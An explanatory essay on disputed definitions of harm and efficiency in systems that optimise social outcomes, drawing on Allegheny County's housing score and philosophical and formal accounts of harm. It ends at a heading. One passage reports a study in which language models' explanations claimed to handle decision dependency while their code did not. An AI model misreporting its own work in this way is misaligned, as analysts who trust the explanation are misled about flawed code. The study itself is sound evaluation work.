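# Disagreement over harm, efficiency and good behaviour in AI systems that optimise social outcomes

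## How a system comes to optimise a social outcome

Some organisations keep a running record of what people do and use software to act on it. A landlord may track rent payments, a county may track emergency room visits, and an online platform may track users' posts. The software helps to decide who gets a warning, a fine, a service or a place on a waiting list. Its owners usually justify it by saying that it will reduce harm, make a service more efficient or improve behaviour. People often disagree sharply about what counts as harm, efficiency or good behaviour, though few would object to the aims themselves. Software that searches for the best action needs a quantity to optimise, so someone has to decide how to measure the aim, and people then gain or lose according to that measure.

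Allegheny County, the area around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has documented one such system in detail. Since August 2020 the county has used a computed score, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, to rank homeless people for long-term housing. The housing is scarce. About 800 units became available in 2019, when the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

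### The parts of the chain

In a smaller, invented example, a housing office installs a system that records rent payments, noise complaints and energy use. The system can fine tenants, warn them or send a support worker. Three tenants, Ana, Ben and Chi, now have well-being scores of 4, 6 and 9, where a higher score means a better life.

The office starts with aims stated in words, such as less harm, an efficient service and good behaviour. The next step, operationalisation, turns an idea such as harm into a rule for measuring it. The office's records don't show harm directly, but they do show noise complaints, so it may decide to count those. The count is a proxy, a recordable measure that stands in for what people care about. From its proxies the office builds an objective, the quantity that the system exists to raise or lower, such as complaints plus weeks of unpaid rent. It also picks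 a threshold, the score at which the system acts, such as three complaints in a month. The system's lever is what it can do to people, in this case the fine, the warning or the visit. Tenants then respond to the system. Ben turns his music down, or his neighbour stops complaining because she does not want him to pay a fine. Either way the count of complaints falls, and the lower count goes into the records that the system uses for its next decision.

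The aim contains all three disputed words, but the office has to decide what they mean at different stages. It defines harm at the operationalisation, when it decides which recorded events show that a tenant is worse off. Harm comes up again at the lever, because a fine also leaves a tenant worse off. The office defines efficiency in the objective, where it weighs results against costs and one tenant's gain against another's loss. It defines good behaviour at the threshold, which separates the conduct it will leave alone from the conduct it will act on.

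Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe the same construction in terms of applied mathematics. An optimisation has decision variables, which represent the available options, an objective, and constraints, which rule some options out. They argue that writing the objective requires value judgements, because someone has to weigh several goals to combine them into one quantity. Constraints can also reflect values. For example, the housing office could forbid fines for any tenant with a score below 5, however much rent a fine would bring in. One of the paper's own examples is a regulatory fine, which in practice results from a bureaucratic and deliberative process. A model may reduce it to a single variable, a sum of money, and leave out the question of whether the agency ought to control that sum.

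Many people would reject the idea of putting well-being on one scale. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) disputes the assumption that developers can infer from people's behaviour what they value and then express it as a number. She borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which the same rapid movement of an eyelid may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and an observer could not tell which from a record of the movement alone. Chi's low energy use might likewise mean thrift, a long absence or a flat that she cannot afford to heat. Anyone who accepts the scores and adds them up must also assume that the step from 4 to 5 for Ana is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9 for Chi.

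### The same chain in Allegheny County

The county aims to house the people who would otherwise come to most harm. It measures harm by four recorded events in the twelve months after an assessment, which it calls "indicators of harm": a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and any use of a shelter or contact with street outreach workers. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) named only the first three, and the county added the fourth, to cover homelessness itself, in a 2025 update.

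Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes how the county scores people for housing. Four statistical models, trained by the county on past cases, each estimate the risk of one event as a score of up to 20. A fixed table converts those scores into points. A score of 20 on the homelessness model becomes 15 points, while a score of 20 on the jail, emergency room or mental health model becomes 5, so homelessness accounts for half of the maximum total and each of the other events for a sixth. The total is then converted to a score from 1 to 10. Single adults who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get housing.

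The county has records of the hospital events only for people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so it could train those two models on 13,673 of the 18,008 assessments.

These systems range from hand-written tables of points to models learned from data, and Allegheny County has used both. Before 2020 it relied on a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, which turned people's own answers about matters such as drug use and self-harm into a score. The present system puts a hand-written table on top of learned models. The problem of definition arises with both methods. With a questionnaire, someone decides which answers earn points. A learned model finds which facts about a person predict a jail booking, but people at the county decided that a jail booking is a harm and that it should count for a third as much as homelessness.

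Decisions about what a system should optimise often depend more on the available data than on a considered view of the aim. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. A company it calls CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and a manager there wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the staff used credit scores instead. The scores came in overlapping bands, so the staff simplified the measure again, to whether a score was above 500. The best models did slightly better than a coin flip for scores near 500, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling low credit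 scores apart, and left out the difficulty of defining a good lead.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. These practitioners wanted a target to be valid, meaning that it captures the intended idea, but also simple, predictable, portable to other settings and affordable. They sometimes swapped one target for another because the first was too hard to predict. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that a definition can change for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues instead that the goals of deployment, "contested as they may be", should guide the formulation, and treats formalising a problem as a policy intervention in itself.

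### When the results come back as data

Once a system begins to act, its records no longer show what would have happened without it. The office might send support workers to five of ten tenants whose records look just like Ana's. One of those five later faces eviction, as do three of the five who get no visit. The recorded risk for the whole group is 40%, but the risk without a visit is 60%. Because the visits reduced evictions, a model that learns from all ten tenants will underestimate the risk to the next tenant like Ana if she gets no help, and may steer the support worker elsewhere.

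Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. In their notation, X is what the records contain about a person, Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the person would have had without the intervention. An office deciding whom to help wants to know E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for someone with those records. A model trained on everybody estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the office did. One remedy is to learn only from people who received no help. This works if, among people with the same records, the choice of whom to help was unrelated to their prospects, and if some people with each kind of record received no help. The second condition would fail if the office had visited all ten tenants, because there would be nobody to learn from.

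Allegheny County faced this problem when it updated its score, because people with high scores had been getting housing for four years. It trained the new models only on people who had not received housing, and gave extra weight to those who most resembled the people who had.

Analysts now use language models for some of this work. Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the request gave no hint, none of the six models in the first round accounted for decision dependency in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of child welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the request specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, the rate rose to 99–100%. The low rates therefore seem to reflect the models' defaults more than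 their ability. In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct it, so an analyst who read only the explanation might think the code had dealt with it.

People also change their conduct once they know what a system counts, which is a separate effect from the statistical one.

### Facts, words and weights

Arguments about these systems tend to mix disagreements that need different treatment. For example, if two flatmates disagree about whether they left the heating on overnight, they disagree about a fact and can settle it by checking the meter.

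People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what a word covers. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) use a person's height as an example and ask whether hair and shoes count. Two people may accept that a man measures 180 cm barefoot and 183 cm in boots, and still give different answers when asked how tall he is. The purpose of the measurement usually settles the question, since the boots matter if he has to fit through a low doorway. With a word like "harm", the purposes themselves conflict, and philosophers have a theory of such contested concepts.

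People can also agree on the facts and on what the words mean but disagree about how much something matters, and measurements and definitions won't settle that disagreement. For example, two parents may agree that their daughter's drumming is loud and makes her happy, but disagree about whether her pleasure is worth the lost evening.

In Allegheny County, whether housing keeps people out of jail is a question of fact, while whether domestic violence belongs among the harms depends on how "harm" is defined. The score does not predict domestic violence; the county asks about it separately and refers victims to specialised programmes with dedicated beds. Whether homelessness deserves half of the points is a question of how to weigh the harms. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly as values, because mathematical language makes the debate less accessible to those whom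 a system affects most.

The county's update shows how easily that happens. Its methodology report presents the change as an improvement in performance, and on one measure it was. Given one person who later became homeless and one who did not, the old score ranked the first higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and the new score does so about 68% of the time. But adding homelessness to the score would naturally make it better at predicting homelessness. The county also had evidence that its housing programmes almost remove the risk of future homelessness. That is a good reason to include homelessness in the score, but it does not establish that the weight should be a half instead of a quarter.

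The weight reduced women's share of high scores, because men in the county's data face a higher risk of homelessness within a year (38% against 26%). Under the new score, women's share of the top-scoring single adults fell from 30% to 23%. Among families with scores of 7 or more, the female share fell from 83% to 71%. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that the update does not "substantially shift the allocation of resources". That conclusion may be fair for race, where the shares hardly moved, but for women it depends on how large a loss counts as substantial.

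### Why an official can leave a word vague

Human institutions often manage without settling such questions in advance. A British statute, the *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014*, defines anti-social behaviour partly as conduct "capable of causing nuisance or annoyance" to people in their homes. It sets no decibel level or number of incidents. Under the same Act, harm "includes" serious ill-treatment or abuse, so the list is open. A judge hearing about one tenant and one run of sleepless nights can decide whether this was a nuisance without deciding how many loud parties equal one threat on the stairs.

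Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that this vagueness is politically useful. People who disagree about whether prison exists for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can write criteria for emergency business loans without saying whether saving jobs matters more than recovering the money. To automate the loan decisions, it would have to choose one aim or give each a weight.

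The housing office's system also needs an exchange rate, in this case between rent and well-being. Suppose it forecasts that a fine would recover two weeks of Ben's unpaid rent and lower his well-being from 6 to 5, while a warning would recover one week and leave him at 6. If a point of well-being counts for half a week's rent, the fine scores 1.5 and the warning scores 1. If a point counts for two weeks' rent, the fine scores 0 and the warning wins. The two tie when a point counts for one week. A housing officer who knows that Ben has just lost his job can choose the warning without naming a rate, but the system can't rank the options without one. Leaving well-being out of the objective sets the rate at zero.

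Some scholars welcome this pressure, as Coyle acknowledges. For example, a court system could use an algorithm to predict reoffending under a rule that equal proportions of different groups get bail, and everyone would know the rule. This argument has some merit, since an officer's unspoken rate may be harsher on Friday than on Monday, and a tenant cannot challenge a rate that nobody has written down. Coyle doubts whether openness about objectives will resolve the conflict where people already distrust the institution, and she thinks trust has to come first.

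An agency can also combine both problems by fixing an objective without announcing it. During the pandemic the British government replaced school examinations with an algorithm that, by Coyle's account, gave most weight to matching each school's past results. The algorithm was meant to prevent grade inflation, but nobody had said so publicly beforehand, when statisticians might have warned of the effects. Strong pupils at historically weak schools lost grades, while small classes, which are common in private schools, were not adjusted. The government abandoned the results within days.

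Allegheny County has published its weights and kept some room for judgement. A coordinator makes the final referral, and the county's Department of Human Services lets staff discuss a case when the score does not fit what the person has told them. By then, the fixed weights have already ranked everyone, and the staff member has to notice that something is wrong and argue for an exception.

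## What counts as harm, and compared with what

Most people would agree that an event harms someone if it makes her life worse, but they can disagree about what it has to be worse than. Suppose the housing office sends Ana a warning about late rent. If the office had done nothing, her well-being score would have stayed at 4. The warning leads her to arrange a payment plan, which raises the score to 5. A visit from a support worker would have raised it to 8. Last month, before she lost some shifts at work, her score was 6.

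| Compared with | Score | Ana's position after the warning (5) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 4 | Better off by 1 |
| Last month | 6 | Worse off by 1 |
| A support worker's visit | 8 | Worse off by 3 |
| A fixed line for a tolerable life | 3 | Above the line, so no harm |

The facts are the same in every row, but the baseline (the situation someone compares the outcome with) changes. Changing the baseline is enough to turn a benefit into a harm.

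### Why the definition carries political weight

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the only purpose for which society may rightfully exercise power over a person "against his will, is to prevent harm to others". Under this principle, which philosophers call the harm principle, the state may not interfere with a choice that harms no one else, however foolish it looks. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle and other mid-level normative principles*, contrasts the harm principle with perfectionism, the view that the state may steer citizens towards flourishing lives, for example by funding the arts or taxing gambling.

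The principle gives little guidance until someone defines harm. Ben's loud music annoys his neighbour. The principle allows the office to fine him if annoyance counts as harm, but not if harm requires an injury or a financial loss. A broad definition therefore lets an authority act more often, but it also weakens the reason for acting, because it includes harms too small to matter much. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a broad definition and doubts that every harm gives people a strong reason to prevent it. An organisation could make serious mistakes if it used a broad definition to identify harms but treated each one as seriously as if it met a narrow definition.

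Harming also differs from wronging. Harming a person means making her worse off in some sense, while wronging her means breaching a duty towards her. Someone who injures an attacker in justified self-defence harms him without wronging him. A support worker who lets herself into Ana's flat without permission, looks round and leaves no trace wrongs Ana, perhaps without harming her.

Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that Mill's principle should cover only harms that are also wrongs. He understood harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in, such as her health, income or home. Losing a home is therefore a harm, while a moment's irritation usually isn't. A café that loses customers to a better café suffers a setback, but the principle doesn't apply because its rival has done nothing wrong. But a setback has to be measured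 from some starting point. Ana's interest in a secure home may be set back compared with last month, or compared with where it would have been with more help.

Other philosophers want to keep moral judgement out of the definition of harm. Ben Bradley, whose 2012 paper *Doing Away with Harm* set off much of the recent debate, points out that a falling boulder harms a person in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it, though a push affects who is to blame. Hanna agrees, and suspects that people tend to call an act harmful because they already think it wrong or badly motivated.

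### The rival accounts

On the temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before. An organisation that keeps records can apply this easily by subtracting one score from the other. But a person's score can change for reasons unconnected with the event. Ana had already fallen from 6 to 4 when the warning arrived, so it would be odd to blame the warning for her being below last month's level. The account can also miss a harm. If Ben is about to rise from 6 to 8 because of a new job, and a dispute over a fine makes him miss the interview, he stays at 6. On this account the fine has not harmed him, although he would have reached 8 without it.

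Non-comparative accounts avoid both problems by dropping the comparison. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that a person harms someone by causing a bad condition such as pain, disease, disability or death. Seana Shiffrin defends a related view with the case of a woman drowning in a river. A rescuer breaks her arm while pulling her out. Shiffrin counts the broken arm as a harm even though the rescue saved the woman's life.

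The non-comparative account of harm is most attractive where no comparison seems possible. Suppose a couple conceive a child during a month when the mother's medicine will give any child she conceives a painful illness. If they had waited, they would have had a different child and this one would never have existed, so she could not have had a better life. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Under a non-comparative account, the couple can still count as having harmed her. Gardner (2014) nevertheless considers the account inadequate, and notes that some philosophers doubt whether it solves the problem at all.

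The hardest cases for a non-comparative account of harm involve people who are doing well. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich, so she is not in a bad condition, but the theft surely harmed her. Likewise, if harm means falling below a fixed line at 3, the housing office could push Chi from 9 to 4 without harming him. Allegheny County's four indicators, such as a jail booking or a stay in a psychiatric ward, work much like a non-comparative list, because each counts as a harm whatever else might have happened to the person.

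On causal accounts, an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, these accounts differ over whether a state is bad in itself, because it is worse than the person's earlier state, or because she would have been better off not being in it. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, defends a contrastive version, in which harm means that one event, rather than a specified alternative, causes a person to be worse off.

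These accounts fit the ordinary idea that people and events cause harm, but they can produce strange results. In one example from the literature, a man called Barney has a painful disease and takes pill A, which partly cures him. He would not have recovered at all without it, but taking pill B as well would have cured him completely. Pill A caused his present state of partial recovery, and he would be better off out of that state if being out of it means being fully cured. One causal account therefore implies that pill A harmed him, although it did him only good.

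Under the counterfactual comparative account, which has the most support, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. In Hanna's version, an event harms Ana if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world. This comparison separates the effect of the warning from the effect of her lost shifts. The account also applies to floods and illnesses as easily as to a landlord's actions.

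Even so, the account does not determine whether to use the first or third row of the table. The warning helped Ana by 1 if the office would otherwise have done nothing, but harmed her by 3 if it replaced a visit that a support worker was about to make. The office's records may not show which of these would have happened.

### Omission and preemption

De Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, reports that Bradley thought the counterfactual comparative account was the most plausible available but that two kinds of case defeated it. Such cases matter because a theory of harm should agree with people's firm judgements about examples. This is one of seven requirements that Bradley set. Rabenberg (2015), in a paper also called *Harm*, finds five of them unobjectionable, including this one.

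In one example of the omission problem, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier if Batman had given him the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because failing to benefit someone is different from harming them.

Hanna replies that the account does not count every failure to give a present as a harm. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin his car and decides against it. In the closest world without that decision, Batman may never have thought of the idea, so Robin would still have no car. The golf clubs are different because Batman had already decided to hand them over. Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harms Robin slightly. He argues that the Joker's interference harms Robin only by making Batman change his mind. If the interference is harmful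 because of its effect on Robin, the change of mind must be harmful too, since it has the same effect. A reader who thinks the loss is too trivial to be a harm could set a minimum size for harms.

Another defender, Justin Klocksiem, focuses on how close the better outcome was to happening. People tend to see a harm if something had to intervene to stop Robin getting the clubs, and a failure to benefit if something would have had to intervene for him to get them. In the housing office case, this would distinguish cancelling Ana's visit the day before from never planning one. Hanna thinks the idea is on the right track but argues that the details of a person's reasons can change which possible world is closest.

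The preemption problem concerns a harm that another harm would have replaced. For example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him and he would have been no better off, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley objects that the heart attack obviously did harm him, and that the cannonball seems irrelevant.

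Hanna answers by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which means harm in one respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it cuts her open, but benefits her overall. An event is harmful in one respect if it is bad in itself, brings about something bad or prevents something good. This definition still doesn't cover part of Batman's case, because the heart attack alone did not deprive him of a future. The same problem arises if two people shoot a man at the same instant and either shot would have killed him, because neither shot made the difference on its own.

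To fill the gap, Hanna borrows the philosopher Neil Feit's idea of plural harm, in which several events can together harm a person even if none does so alone. The man would have lived if neither shot had been fired, and Batman would have lived if there had been no heart attack and no cannonball. Each event then counts as harmful in one respect because it belongs to such a group. The heart attack may still not harm Batman overall, and Bradley concedes that this has some appeal. A man who knew he was about to die either way would have little reason to care which event killed him, unless one hurt more.

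A case from Alastair Norcross poses a further problem for the account. Bobby, who is in anger management, flies into a rage at a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Without his new self-control techniques, Bobby would have dismembered him. Phil is better off than he would otherwise have been, so the choking seems to benefit him. Feit's account gives the same result. Bradley remarks that a person could make his attacks beneficial just by becoming someone who would otherwise do much worse. An organisation could do the same. If the housing office would otherwise issue an automatic eviction notice, it can describe every fine as a benefit.

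Norcross concludes that an act harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been under the appropriate alternative, and that the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. This account gets the right answer about Phil, since people discussing the case naturally compare the choking with leaving him alone. But Norcross admits that harm then becomes too dependent on conversation to play a basic role in ethics. Bradley takes this as a reason to reject the view.

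Hanna instead compares a free act with the closest world in which the agent does not freely do anything of that type, where the agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Bobby chokes Phil because he intends to hurt him, so the comparison is with a world where Bobby doesn't try to hurt Phil at all. This approach relies on the controversial claim that a person who acts freely could have acted otherwise, and it uses different tests for events and free acts. It is also hard to apply to software, which may act on an objective that no single person intended in that form.

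Bradley draws a more radical lesson from the failures. He calls the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing it with better-behaved notions. In Ana's case, the housing office could do this quite easily by reporting that the warning left her one point better off than no action would have and three points worse off than a visit would have, then saying separately whether it owed her a visit. The report would cover everything in dispute without using the word "harm". But laws, professional codes and Mill's principle all use the word, so an office that stopped using it would still have to tell a court or a tenant which of its figures mattered.

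### Writing harm as a formula

Computer scientists have turned these accounts into formulas, since software can't fall back on an informal sense of what harm is. Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account and add a default action, the action with which they compare the one taken. For outcomes that can be listed, their definition is:

harm = Σ P(Y(a₀) = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

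Here a is the action taken, x is the relevant information about the person, y is what happened to her and a₀ is the default action. Each y* is an outcome she might have had under the default, and U measures how good an outcome is for her. The formula calculates how much better each y* would have been than y, and weights the difference by the probability of that y*. The max sets the difference to zero if y* would have been worse, so that a possible benefit can't cancel a possible harm.

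In Ana's case the outcomes are certain. The harm is max(0, 4 − 5) = 0 if the default is no action, and max(0, 8 − 5) = 3 if the default is a visit. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard it as part of the question, just as someone asking how well a medicine works has to say whether the comparison is with a placebo or another medicine.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. An action harms someone if two conditions hold. Her outcome must be below the default, and the action, as opposed to some alternative, must have caused that outcome in place of a better one. The companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*, gives the amount of harm:

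harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The harm is max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), where o is the actual outcome, o′ is the outcome under the alternative, u gives the value of each outcome, and d is the default utility. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest result. A visit would have put Ana at 8, and the warning put her at 5. With a default of 6, her level last month, the warning harms her by min(6, 8) − 5 = 1. With a default of 8 the harm is 3, and with a default of 3 it is 0. The harm also depends on which alternatives were available. If the office employs no support workers, its only alternative was to do nothing, and the warning harms nobody even with a default of 6.

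The definition handles preemption through its test of causation. An event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, provided that the outcome would have been different without the event when some other facts are held as they were. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death. The golf clubs case depends on the default. Robin has no claim to expect clubs, so going without them leaves him at the default. If he were a caddy who had received clubs from Batman every season, the default would be higher, and Batman would have harmed him by not giving him any.

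Beckers and colleagues accept that people may dispute the default, and they regard this as a strength. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tipping is normal, but not in a European country without that custom. People can also dispute the alternatives. In one of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its own driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. The manufacturer counts only those two actions as options, because its rules give a driver ten seconds to take over and the crash was eight seconds away. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he could have swerved safely. The formal model can't be used to settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about whether an alert belonged on the list of options.

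The choice of default can change which decision is made, as well as how an outcome is described. In another of their examples, a patient can take medicine that keeps her stable, worth 0.5, or have surgery with a 90% chance of curing her, worth 1, and a 10% chance of killing her, worth 0. If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 of harm and the surgery an expected 0.1, so the rule of least harm favours surgery. If she has lived with the medicine for years and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery an expected 0.05, so the same rule favours the medicine even though the treatments have not changed.

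Each team has found cases where the other's definition seems to give the wrong answer. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If standard practice is the default action, the doctor followed the default, so there is no harm under the formula of Richens and colleagues. They reply that anyone who asks about this patient probably wants a comparison with no treatment. That seems right, but someone still has to work out which default fits the question.

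Their counterexample concerns a drowning soldier and an officer on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer stays. The officer stays, and the soldier is shot dead. The alternative definition implies that the officer harmed him, because it holds fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, and on that assumption a rescue would have worked. In reality, no rescue could have worked. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case and reasonably treat it as an unsolved problem about causation in general, but a system that used their definition would have the same problem.

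Some of the disagreement comes from the distinction between harming someone and wronging them. If a thief takes Bob's money and someone else repays Bob before he notices, Richens and colleagues say the theft was still harmful. Their critics reply that it wronged Bob but didn't harm him.

### Why an average can hide harm

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 would do well without help. Policy A rescues 10 of the other 50 and harms nobody, so 60 do well. Policy B rescues 30 of the other 50 but causes bad outcomes for 20 people who would have done well without it, so 60 again do well (50 + 30 − 20). An organisation that counts only good outcomes will rate the policies equally.

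Richens and colleagues prove that the average effect of an action, compared with the default, always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Policies A and B both have an average gain of 10, but A's is 10 − 0 and B's is 30 − 20. Someone who sees only the average can't tell that policy B involves a trade-off between people, and so can't ask whether its 30 rescues make up for its 20 ruined lives.

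A trial compares one group under a policy with another group without it, so nobody is observed in both conditions. For either policy, a trial would show that 60 in 100 people do well with it and 50 in 100 do well without it. Those results are consistent with the policy ruining anywhere from 0 to 40 people in 100, because the 40 who do badly under it might all have done badly anyway, or might all have been fine without it. More data of this kind would not narrow the range. To narrow it, an analyst needs a model of how the policy affects different people, and the accuracy of the harm estimate then depends on the accuracy of that model.

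Once they have an estimate, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm:

V = U − λh

The symbol h stands for harm, and λ, called harm aversion, is the extra weight that harm receives. If each person who does well counts as 1, policy A scores 60 whatever λ is, and policy B scores 60 − 20λ. When λ is 0.5, policy B scores 50, the same as leaving everybody alone, and at any higher λ it scores less. Medical statisticians have argued over the choice of λ. As Beckers and colleagues describe the debate, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, which amounts to setting λ to zero, while Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give harm extra weight.

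The penalty can make a practical difference. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to results from randomised trials. Near the dose with the largest average effect, small gains came with large increases in harm. A somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. These figures are the model's estimates, and nobody observed which patients a lower dose would have spared from harm.

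Penalising risk does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an investor called Alice asks a software assistant to manage her money. The assistant can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant built to avoid variation in returns never makes this trade, and if the penalty for variation is large enough it cancels her investment, because it treats swings in the market as if it had caused them. An assistant built to avoid harm never lowers her expected return. Richens and colleagues also prove that, for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in the world will make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains. The proof, which uses their own definition of harm and some mild assumptions about preferences, shows that such a change exists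 but not how likely it is.

The rival definition gives different figures even for a simple comparison of treatments. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default and find that treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have survived the disease.

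Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 1 fails 40% of patients, and half of those die, which is 20% of all patients. Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, or 16% of all patients. For treatment 2, they count all 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed, because the treatment killed them first. They object that making no treatment the default would absurdly imply that a doctor who refuses to treat anybody harms nobody.

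The objection is good, but their own choice of doing well as the default has an awkward result in the case of the 100 people. Suppose policy B would rescue the same 10 people as policy A and another 20. Under that default, policy A harms those 20, because policy B would have rescued them, and policy B harms the 20 it ruins. The two policies count as equally harmful, so the default doesn't distinguish ruining people from failing to rescue them.

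Neither baseline seems right for every organisation. A landlord who is allowed to fine tenants should probably have to show that they are no worse off than if he had left them alone, which is close to Mill's concern. A hospital that withholds a standard treatment can't defend itself by pointing out that its patients would have died at home. The cases differ because the landlord and the hospital owe people different things. But if duties set the baseline, a measure of harm includes a view about right and wrong, and Bradley's attempt to keep the two apart is hard to carry out in practice.

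### Adding up harm across people

A policy affects many people, so an organisation also has to decide whom it will recognise as a possible victim and then combine the harm to each person into a single figure. Beckers and colleagues show that the obvious method, adding up the individual harms, causes problems even for someone who treats a unit of harm to Ana as equal to a unit of harm to Chi.

Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The harm falls on people at random under one policy and only on members of a poor minority under the other. The total harm is the same, but most people would judge the policies very differently. Risk raises a similar problem. A policy that is certain to harm one person out of 100 has the same expected harm as one that gives each of the 100 a 1% chance of harm. Psychologists have found that people are especially troubled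 by the policy that singles out a victim.

Hoda Heidari and colleagues proposed to handle this by adjusting each person's probability of harm before adding. The total becomes w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ), where p is a person's risk and w is a function that reflects how people weigh risks. If w(1%) is 0.5%, the policy that spreads the risk scores 0.5 and the policy that is certain to harm one person scores 1. If w(1%) is 2%, the policy that spreads the risk scores 2 and is the worse of the two. People often seem to do both, ignoring the small risks of everyday life, such as driving, and exaggerating unfamiliar ones.

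Beckers and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle from Norcross. Many people judge that one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches. They also judge that the headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that this risk is worse than the single death. The three judgements form a circle, so no ranking fits them all. But the risk in the second judgement comes from driving to a pharmacy for headache tablets, while the risk in the third comes from poisonous gas over a city. If people discount the familiar risk and inflate the frightening one, they are judging two different situations, and their judgements no longer form a circle.

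That explains the judgements but doesn't show that a government should adopt them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that road deaths rose as a result. A policy that weighed the risks as these travellers did would have repeated their mistake. But people may also accept the risk of driving because they value being able to go where they like, which isn't obviously an error.

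To account for unfairness between groups, Beckers and colleagues suggest that the organisation add up the individual harms, then add a fixed penalty, α, if the average harm in any group exceeds the overall average by more than a margin, β. If α is large enough, any policy that keeps every group within the margin will beat one that does not. If every policy exceeds the margin for some group, they all incur the same penalty and the sum of individual harms decides between them. Someone has to choose both numbers and list the groups in advance. The list might include ethnic minorities and women but omit the residents of a mixed, middle-class neighbourhood where a new motorway will be built.

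## What counts as efficient or effective

A service can avoid harming anyone and still waste money, so the people who run it also have to show that it is effective or efficient. They often treat the two words as synonyms. A policy is effective if it achieves its stated aim, and cost-effective if it gets more of the intended result for the money than the alternatives do. Economic efficiency is broader because it depends on whether another policy would have left everyone affected better off.

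Suppose the housing office receives 20 noise complaints a month and wants fewer than 10. Warnings would cost £400 a month and cut complaints to 12, while visits from support workers would cost £2,400 and cut them to 8. Only the visits are effective, because they meet the target. Warnings are cheaper per complaint avoided, though, at £50 against £200. The visits would avoid four more complaints than the warnings for an extra £2,000, or £500 each.

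The office can't tell from these figures whether avoiding a complaint is worth £500, because they don't show how much the noise matters to people. Similarly, Allegheny County's evidence that its housing programmes almost remove the risk of future homelessness suggests that the programmes are effective, but it doesn't show whether another use of the money would do more good.

### Three policies at the same cost

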